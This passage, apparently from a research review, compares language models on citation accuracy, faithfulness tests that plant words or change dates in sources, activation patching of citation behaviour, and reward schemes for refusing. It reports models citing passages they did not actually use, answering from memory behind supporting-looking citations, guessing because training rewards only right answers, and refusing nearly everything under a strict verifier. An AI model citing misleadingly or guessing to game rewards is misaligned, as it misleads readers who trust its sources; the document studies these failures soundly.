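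Haiku often followed a cited answer with an uncited recap. It also misquoted, with only 69.0% of its quotes passing the check, compared with 98.9% for Sonnet and 100% for Opus. It sometimes wrote quotations into its sentences instead of putting them in the citation markers. When the software removed the markers, so little of Haiku's own wording remained that fewer than half of its 792 sentences counted as claims. Some of these quotations may have been useful to a reader but earned no credit.

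Size seems to affect citation accuracy most among very small models. *Citation Failure* (2025) reports that citation scores rose with size in two model families, mostly below 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 scored 71.1 at 1.7 billion parameters, 86.8 at 8 billion and 89.3 at 32 billion. Llama scored 27.2 at 1 billion and 78.7 at 8 billion. Using keyword search to choose the passages to cite scored about 73 with either Llama model, far better than the 1B model's own citations and slightly worse than the 8B model's. A product built on a very small model could therefore use keyword search to choose its citations.

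Models that are not small by most standards can also fail to copy text exactly. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 questions from vets, using up to ten research articles per question. The models had to quote the articles and give line numbers, and they averaged about 31 quotes per answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of valid quotes, 93%. Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters, had the lowest, with exact matches for 42%. The answers in the clinical test had far fewer quotes, which may be why most models copied them reliably.

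### Exact quotes that leave something out

Claude Opus 5's quotes matched the guideline character for character 99.5% of the time, but they left out details of its claims. In one answer, it advised telling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote gave the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting week.

Of the 401 Opus claims that had a matching quote but not full support, 347 failed because of an unsupported detail like this one. Another 40 overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should" into "must".

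Longer claims have more details to support, and about 52% of Opus's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But if Opus had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4, with its support rate at each length unchanged, its overall support rate would have risen only from 37.8% to about 45%, still well below GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

The amount of quotation explains some of the differences too. GPT-5 mini quoted about 1.4 characters for each character of claim, and GPT-5.4 mini about 0.85, which may be why the older model did better. But Opus and Gemini 3.8 Flash both quoted about 1.2, and Gemini's quotes fully supported nearly twice as large a share of its claims as Opus's did. Opus must have quoted less suitable passages or put more details into its claims.

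Some of the failures came from the prompt, which asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang and colleagues dropped the word "short" and asked for a passage supporting every point of the claim, Opus's final rate rose to 54.0%, GPT-5.4's to 88.2% and GPT-5.4 mini's to 78.6%. Opus gained 17 points over its main run, which was the worst of its three, and about 13 over their average. The larger tiers stayed ahead. GPT-4.1 mini fell to 8.3% because it attached even fewer citations.

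The judge was probably also a little too strict. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but each thought four or five of the 30 claims it marked "partially supported" were fully supported. Correcting this would help Opus more than GPT-5.4, because the judge marked 399 of Opus's claims "partially supported", compared with 122 of GPT-5.4's.

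### Was the missing evidence in the guidelines?

A claim that goes beyond its quote may still come from the guideline. To check, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the sections each model had read for passages that supported the missing details. It found supporting passages for 316 of the 345 Opus claims it examined. Adding these to the 244 fully supported claims raises the share of Opus claims with support from 37.1% to 85.1%.

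The search almost eliminated the gap between tiers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both reached about 93%, and the two DeepSeek models were about one point apart. The smaller models apparently took their claims from the guidelines about as often as the larger ones did, but were worse at choosing quotes to show it.

The figures after the search could be somewhat high. Software confirmed that each new passage was in the guideline, but no second judge checked that it supplied the missing detail. The new evidence could also come from a section that the model had read but not cited, so a reader who opened only the sections Opus originally cited might find support for fewer than 85.1% of its claims.

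Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 38.6%, but the sources may support some of its remaining claims. The search covered only claims that already had a matching quote and partial support, so it excluded any that Haiku had left uncited or misquoted.

Full support does not make a claim medically correct, since a guideline can be out of date, and it does not rule out post-rationalisation.

### When models search for themselves

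A model's tier predicts its citation accuracy less reliably when it searches the live web. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models write research reports from the web. Software then fetched each cited page, and an LLM judge decided whether the page supported the facts in the sentence citing it.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of citations that passed this check, at 76.8%. The small Haiku 4.5 came second at 68.9%, ahead of both the mid-tier Sonnet 4.5 (51.8%) and the newer Opus 4.6 (54.2%). GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% and GPT-5 Mini 38.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were about three points apart.

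These models worked from different sources, and the amount of searching seems to affect the score. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% and Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. A model that searches more could look worse at citing than one that stops early. Their scoring also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model that cites sparingly may lose marks for sentences the citation was not meant to support.

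Each model may also have answered only 30 queries, rather than the 130 the paper describes. The models' published success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, and several of them are impossible with 130 queries.

### Answer faithfulness in small and large models

Tests of answer faithfulness cover more model sizes, but they do not measure citations.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models for use in German public administration. The models answered questions in German from supplied texts, including Wikipedia passages, government documents and whole laws. GPT-4o Mini split the answers into claims and checked each claim against the text.

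| Size class | Models | Average faithfulness | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 billion parameters | 8 | 0.81 | 0.77–0.83 |
| 20–70 billion | 9 | 0.76 | Not given |
| Up to 20 billion | 22 | 0.61 | 0.20–0.81 |

Large models score higher on average, but the best small model, Microsoft's 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4, matched the average of the largest class. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored lowest. Small models vary so much that their average is a poor guide to any one of them. EnterpriseRAG found almost no difference in faithfulness among Qwen3 models from 8 to 235 billion parameters.

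Some of the low scores in MÖVE may reflect poor German. In the benchmark's summarisation test, Gemma 2 2B and the first SmolLM wrote only about 40% of their summaries in German. Models also scored lower on long documents. Qwen3 4B scored 0.88 on short government texts and 0.63 on full laws. The average across all 39 models was 0.54 on the laws and 0.76 on each of the other two sets.

The grader also scored paraphrases and reasonable inferences lower than literal wording, so Dalerci and colleagues treat its scores as a coarse measure. This scoring pattern may partly explain why GPT-OSS 120B ranked first for factual correctness but only seventeenth for faithfulness.

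Two models of the same size can differ more than a small model and a very large one. In the tests for the Zanzibar medical assistant, Ren compared Gemma 4 E4B with Gemma 3n E4B, an earlier Google model in the same size class. The table shows the share of answers that contradicted the supplied passages or added unsupported claims.

| Prompt | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 3n E4B | Qwen3.5, 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
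| Original | 2.6% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Asks for specific treatment before referral | 3.3% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Also sets out the steps of a consultation | 3.6% | 6.7% | 0.97% |

Gemma 4 gave about half as many unfaithful answers as Gemma 3n. With the first two prompts, Gemma 4 did about as well as a model with roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The assistant prints citations, but this test did not score them.

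Caution can't explain much of why Gemma 4 gave fewer unfaithful answers than Gemma 3n. On 312 clinical cases from Kenya, Gemma 4 avoided the question on 32.7%, typically by advising the user to see a doctor, compared with 1.9% for Gemma 3n. The second prompt cut Gemma 4's avoidance rate to 3.2%, yet its rate of unfaithful answers stayed at about half of Gemma 3n's. Its answers to the Kenyan cases did still cover fewer of the key facts than Gemma 3n's.

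On the same cases with the second prompt, a judge marked 11 of Gemma 3n's answers and one of Gemma 4's as dangerous. A second model reviewed these 12 answers and judged that about ten of Gemma 3n's were real errors and that Gemma 4's was a false alarm. No clinician has confirmed these verdicts.

### Showing a small model more of each source

A small model may also cite badly because it is shown too little of its sources. Chaganti (2026) tested this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* with a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a laptop. The model wrote cited reports on 63 research questions, each taken from the title and abstract of a recent paper. It worked from papers found by a search in one version, and from papers cited in the recent paper in the other.

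Chaganti's measure, "cited claim faithfulness", is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. Other studies call this citation correctness, and it does not test whether the model used the source. The table shows how the measure changed as the model received more characters from the start of each paper.

| Characters shown per paper | Papers found by search | Papers the authors cited |
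|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 36.7% |
| 800 | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 58.0% |

Showing 1,500 characters instead of 400 raised the score by 13 points for papers found by search and 21 points for papers the authors cited. The 13-point gain is about as large as the gap between GPT-5.4 and its mini version in the clinical test, though the two tests are too different to compare closely. Most of the improvement came between 400 and 800 characters. A second automatic judge also found large gains, though it disagreed with the first on about a quarter of individual claims.

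The cause could be the kind of text the model was given as much as the amount. The first 400 characters of a paper may contain only the title and part of the abstract, while 1,500 can include the whole abstract and some of the introduction. Chaganti did not try passages of different lengths from elsewhere in the papers.

Even when the model saw 1,500 characters of each paper, about 42% of the cited claims lacked support. This figure excludes sentences with no citation, which made up more than half of the total. The search found about 43% of the papers that the original authors had cited, and the model cited over 90% of the ones found, so its coverage stayed near 40% however much of each paper it saw.

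In a separate test, checking shorter reports after they were written and removing the rejected claims raised the share of supported claims from 44% to 69%. However, the share of the authors' sources that the reports cited fell from 39% to 27%.

Chaganti argues from these results against trying a bigger model first. The results do suggest that developers should try showing a small model more of each source. Doing so added only about 235 tokens to the model's output and kept each task to around 45 seconds. But the study didn't test a larger model, so it doesn't show how much one would have gained from the same text.

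## Does a citation show which source the model used?

A citation is only weak evidence of which source a model used. In one test of a 7-billion-parameter model, copying four words of an answer into another passage caused up to 15% of the citations to switch to that passage.

### Why it matters what the model used

If a cited passage supports a claim, a reader may not care whether the model used that passage. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls citing a supporting passage corroborative attribution and points out that it does not depend on the model. If another model wrote the same sentence, the same citation would support it.

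*ContextCite* (2024) studies contributive attribution, which means finding the sources that caused a model to write a statement. This can help explain errors. For example, a model might misread a passage about the Forth Road Bridge and write that the Forth Bridge opened in 1964. No passage supports that claim, but contributive attribution should lead to the passage the model misread.

Wallat and colleagues argue that citation faithfulness matters most in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may struggle to judge whether a passage supports a claim. In the conference version of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), they add that readers who knew a model had used the cited document could judge the answer by that document's credibility.

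To test whether a citation is faithful, researchers change the passages and ask the question again. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet:

- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or base it on something else.
- If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

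### The first planting test

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant material on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give grounded answers. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each supplied with five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. A bare phrase gives no facts about the question, so they treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

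When the phrase was added to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The 57% is how often the model cited planted text when it was placed where it was likely to attract a citation, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. The 12% also counts only the 936 of 1,344 reruns in which the original phrase reappeared in the answer. If the 57% leaves out the other reruns too, the rate across all reruns could be as low as 36–40%.

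### Four words about Heath Ledger

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control. Their prompt tells the model to answer using only five numbered passages, to end each sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages do not contain the answer. The test then has three steps:

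1. The model answers the question.
2. Software copies four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, choosing the four with the most characters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again. Software finds the sentence closest to the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. Passage 1, from the article on Heath Ledger, gave the answer, and the model named Ledger and cited that passage. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there, unchanged.

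### Subtracting the control

A model might cite a passage whether or not it contains the planted words. To allow for this, Khan and Bhuyan run the same test without the planted words and subtract:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 sentences (14.0%) with the words planted and for none of the 371 without them. The attributable rate is the difference between the two, 14.0 percentage points.

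The control has to be zero because of how the test is designed. In the main version, the researchers chose a retrieved passage that the original answer did not cite and inserted the words there. Deleting the words restores the original input exactly, and the model always picks its most likely next token, so it writes the same answer again, without citing that passage. The researchers checked this logic on 10,720 records and found six exceptions, all from answers that repeated an identical sentence.

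In another version, the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If the scorer accepts a citation anywhere in the answer, the control is 100%, again because of how the researchers chose the passage. After planting, the model cited these passages 79–90% of the time. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, although the 79–90% alone would suggest very frequent post-rationalisation. With a stricter scorer, which counts only a citation on the matching sentence, the control is about zero and the attributable rate is 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues describe checking for citations on the same statement, so this problem may not affect their 55%.

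A third version swaps in a passage from a different question and then adds the planted words. Because this changes two things at once, nobody can know in advance how often models would cite the swapped passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan ran this control and found that models did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

### Training on correct answers did not help

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5 7B with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from that model. All three were trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on citations.

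The table shows the attributable rate for each model in the main version of the test. The passages came from Wikipedia for the first three datasets and from other web pages for RAGTruth.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
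| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Across the three Wikipedia datasets, the original model moved about one citation in eight. All four models moved far fewer on RAGTruth. RAGTruth has longer answers and a different kind of passage, but the study doesn't show which difference matters. A rate from a single dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

None of the agents was clearly more faithful than the model it came from. Search-R1 and ReSearch had slightly higher rates on some datasets and slightly lower rates on others, but these differences could be due to chance. R-Search had higher rates on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

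Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that training for correct answers teaches a model nothing about citing honestly is somewhat stronger than their data support. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, which would have halved the original model's rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. On RAGTruth, the rate started at 2.9% and could not have fallen by 7 points.

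The agents had learned to search several times before answering, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. This may explain why "I don't know" replies ranged from 15% for R-Search on HAGRID and RAGTruth to 52% for Search-R1 on QAMPARI. On QAMPARI alone, the range was 33–52%, even though the four models were the same size and received the same prompt and passages.

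In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, Search-R1 gave the most "I don't know" replies on every dataset. But when Chandradevan and colleagues let Search-R1 search and returned an empty list each time, it never refused. Khan and Bhuyan suggest that an agent that would normally search again says "I don't know" when it can't search, though they did not test this. They also did not label which passages held the answer, so these replies include both correct and incorrect refusals.

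Refusals affect the citation results too, because the test covers only answered questions. It also excludes answers that break the format. For Search-R1 on QAMPARI, this left 186 of the 500 questions.

### Post-rationalisation or obedience?

A model that cites the altered passage may just be following instructions. The prompt instructs it to answer from the passages, and the altered passage contains words planted from the answer. The prompt also allows at most one citation per sentence, so the model can't keep the old citation and add the new one.

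Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading and say that checking a sample of the cases by hand would show how often it applies. A checker would decide whether each altered passage now supports the sentence. The Heath Ledger case looks more like word matching, because the planted fragment breaks off before naming the role and passage 4 never mentions the film. But if someone added "opened in March 1890" to a passage about the Forth Bridge's paint, the passage would then give the date, and a model could reasonably cite it.

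Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows the planted words. If many of these citations are reasonable, the penalty would teach the model to ignore passages that support its answer.

The position of the planted words could also matter. They were always at the end of the passage, where a model might give text more weight. Placing them at random positions would test this.

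Even a clear case of word matching doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model might have learned from passage 1 that Ledger played the Joker and then put the wrong passage number after the sentence. A model that answered from memory might also cite the passage that best supports its answer and keep citing it after planting. The 14.0% therefore doesn't estimate how many answers came from memory, and the other 86.0% of citations are not necessarily faithful.

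### What makes a model start a citation?

Looking inside a model may show more directly what a citation depends on. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The numbers these parts produce are called activations.

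The researchers ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a distractor, an unrelated fact with a similar sentence structure. They told the model to cite the document only if it used that document. After the answer, the model could open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The difference between its scores for these two tokens measures how strongly it leans towards citing.

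Activation patching copies the activations of one part of the model from one run into the other and measures how far this leaning shifts:

patching score = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

Suppose the leaning is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor. If copying one part's activations from the relevant run into the distractor run raises the leaning to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference.

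The main evidence is that swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Since the question is the same in both runs and only the documents differ, van Dort and Heuss infer that these activations record whether the document also mentioned Uganda. The model seems to match names between the question and the document, and whether it cites seems to depend on that match.

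Many other parts of the model contribute to citing, especially in layers 10 to 20. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring one head typically brought back only 10–30%, so a citation seems to require several signals at once.

The activations at the answer itself ("Kampala") had an effect in some late layers but were not among the most important. They should have been if the model cited a document because it had found the answer there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

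A model could also have almost always cited the right document by matching names, because the relevant document named the subject of the question and the distractor was about something else. If the question asked for Uganda's capital, a document about Uganda that omitted the capital would better test whether the model cites a document only because it names the subject.

### Turning citations up and down

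Van Dort and Heuss then scaled the output of the model parts they had identified. Multiplying it by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of the parts most necessary for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

Across the full set of questions, turning these parts up made the model cite correctly more often, but also cite irrelevant documents slightly more often. These parts seem to control how readily the model cites more than how well it judges a source.

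The same change helped only a little on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, each of which comes with several documents. It raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

The patching results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, tested on one short document at a time with questions that share a single template. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) suggests that other sizes may work differently. It compared correct and incorrect citations in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the 3B model, the contributions of the attention and feed-forward layers pointed in more similar directions when a citation was correct. In the 8B model, the most accurate detector showed the opposite pattern, but two other detectors did not. The study measured whether the source supported the claim, not whether the model used the source, so this is only indirect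 evidence about faithfulness.

### Do larger models answer from memory more often?

The planting tests show no trend with size. Command R+ moved 57% of its citations and Qwen2.5 7B moved 14.0%. Both tests used Natural Questions and planted words in retrieved passages that the answer had not cited. But the researchers chose the planted words and the passages differently, and gave the models different citation instructions. Wallat and colleagues also left out reruns in which the original phrase did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case.

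Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) provide a better comparison in *Cited but Unused*, using five sizes of Qwen2.5. Their test changes a fact instead of planting words. They find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, replace it in all the passages with a false one, and ask again. If the model repeats the false number, it used the passages. If it gives the original number, it must have answered from memory, because the passages no longer contain that number.

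For example, one question asked when the Seljuk Empire began and ended, and the researchers changed the passages to give 1866. Qwen2.5 7B still answered correctly that the empire began in 1037, and it cited passages 1 and 2.

| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, number with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
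| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, though the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B models are less certain than the gap between the smallest and largest. Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory nearly twice as often as Qwen2.5 7B, so model family matters about as much as size. From 3B upwards, the models cited sources about as often for answers from memory as for their other answers. The two smallest models cited sources much less often for both kinds of answer.

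Larger models may answer from memory more often because they know more. Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory for 13.2% of the facts it could state without any passages, and for 2.9% of the others. Even when it knew the original number, it usually followed the altered passages. For instance, it wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, a wrong answer with a faithful citation because the date came from the passage it cited.

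The test partly measures how well a model resists implausible claims. The main results use dates moved by 18 to 40 years. When Abbas and colleagues moved them by only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7B model and 8.5% for the 14B model. Moving them by more than a century raised the rates to 16.3% and 17.6%, which almost closed the gap between the two sizes.

In about a quarter of its records, the 14B model gave the false number from the passages, stated the number it remembered and warned that the source might be wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as using the passages. If they were left out, the model's rate of answers from memory would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. This kind of answer is probably the most useful to a reader, because it reports the source's number and gives a reason to check it.

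Four entailment models, used to check whether cited passages supported the answers, did no better than chance at distinguishing answers from memory from the rest. They failed partly because they overlooked a changed date. In this test, the cited passages contradicted the answers from memory. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the number it gave, so a checker that compared the numbers would have flagged all 35. Abbas and colleagues argue that checks of support are bound to fail because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary post-rationalised citations, where the passage supports the claim, but not of the citations in this test.

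Abbas and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the largest models. Because their test needs only a model's replies, researchers could also run it on commercial models whose internal workings they can't see.

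## Does training models to reason improve refusal?

Training a model to reason usually makes it refuse less often if the training rewards only correct answers. A different reward can reverse this. When a model has passages to check, the effect of thinking before answering varies by model.

### Why refusals earn nothing

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems. The model attempts each question several times, and a verifier (a program or another model) compares each final answer with the answer key and gives the attempt a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the first model's weights to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

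The simplest reward gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A three-way reward also subtracts a point for a wrong answer.

| | Right answers only | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Average for answering with a 20% chance of being right | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average for answering with an 80% chance of being right | 0.8 | 0.6 |
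| When refusing scores better | Never | Below a 50% chance |

Guessing raises benchmark scores for the same reason, but here the scoring also changes the model. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and produces one right answer, two wrong answers and a refusal. If only right answers get a point, the average reward is 0.25, and training discourages the refusal as much as each wrong answer because both score zero. If none of the attempts is right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. This reward therefore never encourages refusal.

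Under the three-way reward, the same four attempts average −0.25, so the refusal scores above average and becomes more likely. This happens whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for refusing that depends on how often the model's attempts succeed, from +1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed. The break-even chance of success is still 50%, but the incentive to answer above that point and refuse below it is stronger. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for refusing in a similar way for search agents, and lowers it if the model starts refusing too often, since refusing takes less work than several searches.

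None of these rewards depends on citations, and Khan and Bhuyan found no clear gain in citation faithfulness from training on right answers.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much this training reduces refusals. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but all the problems were solvable, so that reply never earned a reward.

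Refusals fell in every model. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in a dataset called UMWP before training and 8% afterwards.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals to answer them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by making small changes, such as replacing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" with "the set of some positive integers". The table compares standard training with the new mixture. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer. The last two columns show accuracy on solvable maths problems.

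| Model | UMWP refusals | SelfAware refusals | MATH-500 accuracy | AMC 23 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

The smallest model hardly learned to refuse unanswerable maths problems from this mixture, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. It was the only maths specialist of the four models, so its size may not be the reason.

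Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because training on maths carried over to factual questions. But they tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything other than maths would do just as well on SelfAware.

### TruthRL's three-way reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the three-way reward on factual questions, with and without retrieved passages. They trained models on CRAG questions and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table gives averages over all four datasets, with refusals calculated as the remainder. The two-way reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong answer or a refusal.

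| Model and reward | With passages: right | Wrong | Refused | Without passages: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
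| Qwen2.5 7B, two-way | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated refusals in both models. With passages, Llama still gave fewer wrong answers than before, because it had become better at finding the right ones. Without passages, its wrong answers rose by 10 points.

When given passages, Llama trained with the three-way reward answered correctly 7.8 points less often than with the two-way reward, and incorrectly 28.9 points less often. Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for refusing. With values of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, answering earns more on average than refusing when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. On CRAG, Llama's refusal rates under these rewards were 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%.

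Wei and colleagues also trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the three-way reward. These results are for CRAG with passages and were calculated from the published scores.

| Size | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.1% → 38.1% | 45.4% → 16.2% | 9.5% → 45.7% |
| 7B | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 12.6% → 32.3% |
| 32B | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% | 16.7% → 23.6% |

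Before training, the 3B model gave far more wrong answers than the 32B one. After training, all three sizes gave about the same number of wrong answers, and the larger models correctly answered many questions that the 3B model refused. Across the four datasets, a trained Llama 3.3 70B gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 (21.0% against 28.3%), but also fewer right ones (50.9% against 65.1%).

The method depends heavily on a good verifier. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that checked answers, Llama learned to refuse about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right. The strict program probably marked many good answers as wrong, which made refusing the safest choice.

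The reward follows the knowledge-bound rule, since a correct answer from memory earns a point even if no passage supports it. A system that has to answer from its sources would need a verifier that also checks whether the passages support the answer.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted the questions into six kinds. KUQ and CoCoNot appear in several rows because they contain questions of several kinds.

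| Kind | Example | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, KUQ, CoCoNot |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | FalseQA, (QA)², KUQ, CoCoNot |
| Stale | What is the latest audience score for a television series? | FreshQA, CoCoNot |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | MoralChoice, KUQ, CoCoNot |
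| Missing context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | ALCUNA, BBQ, BIG-Bench Disambiguate, MediQ, MuSiQue, QASPER, SQuAD 2.0, WorldSense, UMWP, altered GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament? | SituatedQA, KUQ, CoCoNot |

A few of these datasets resemble grounded question answering. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage and QASPER supplies a scientific paper, and both include some questions that the text doesn't answer. Most of the other datasets supply no sources.

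The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer directly. Asking for clarification or correcting a false premise also counted as declining. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its prompt included the correct label for each question, which could have biased its verdicts.

Size made almost no difference to how often Llama 3.1 refused to answer unanswerable questions. It refused 66% of them at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion.

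Kirichenko and colleagues studied reasoning by comparing versions of the same model before and after further training. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 were trained to imitate written reasoning. Tülu 3, a series built on Llama 3.1, was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

| Models compared | Accuracy on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
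| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 Distill 70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after reinforcement learning | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after reinforcement learning | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |

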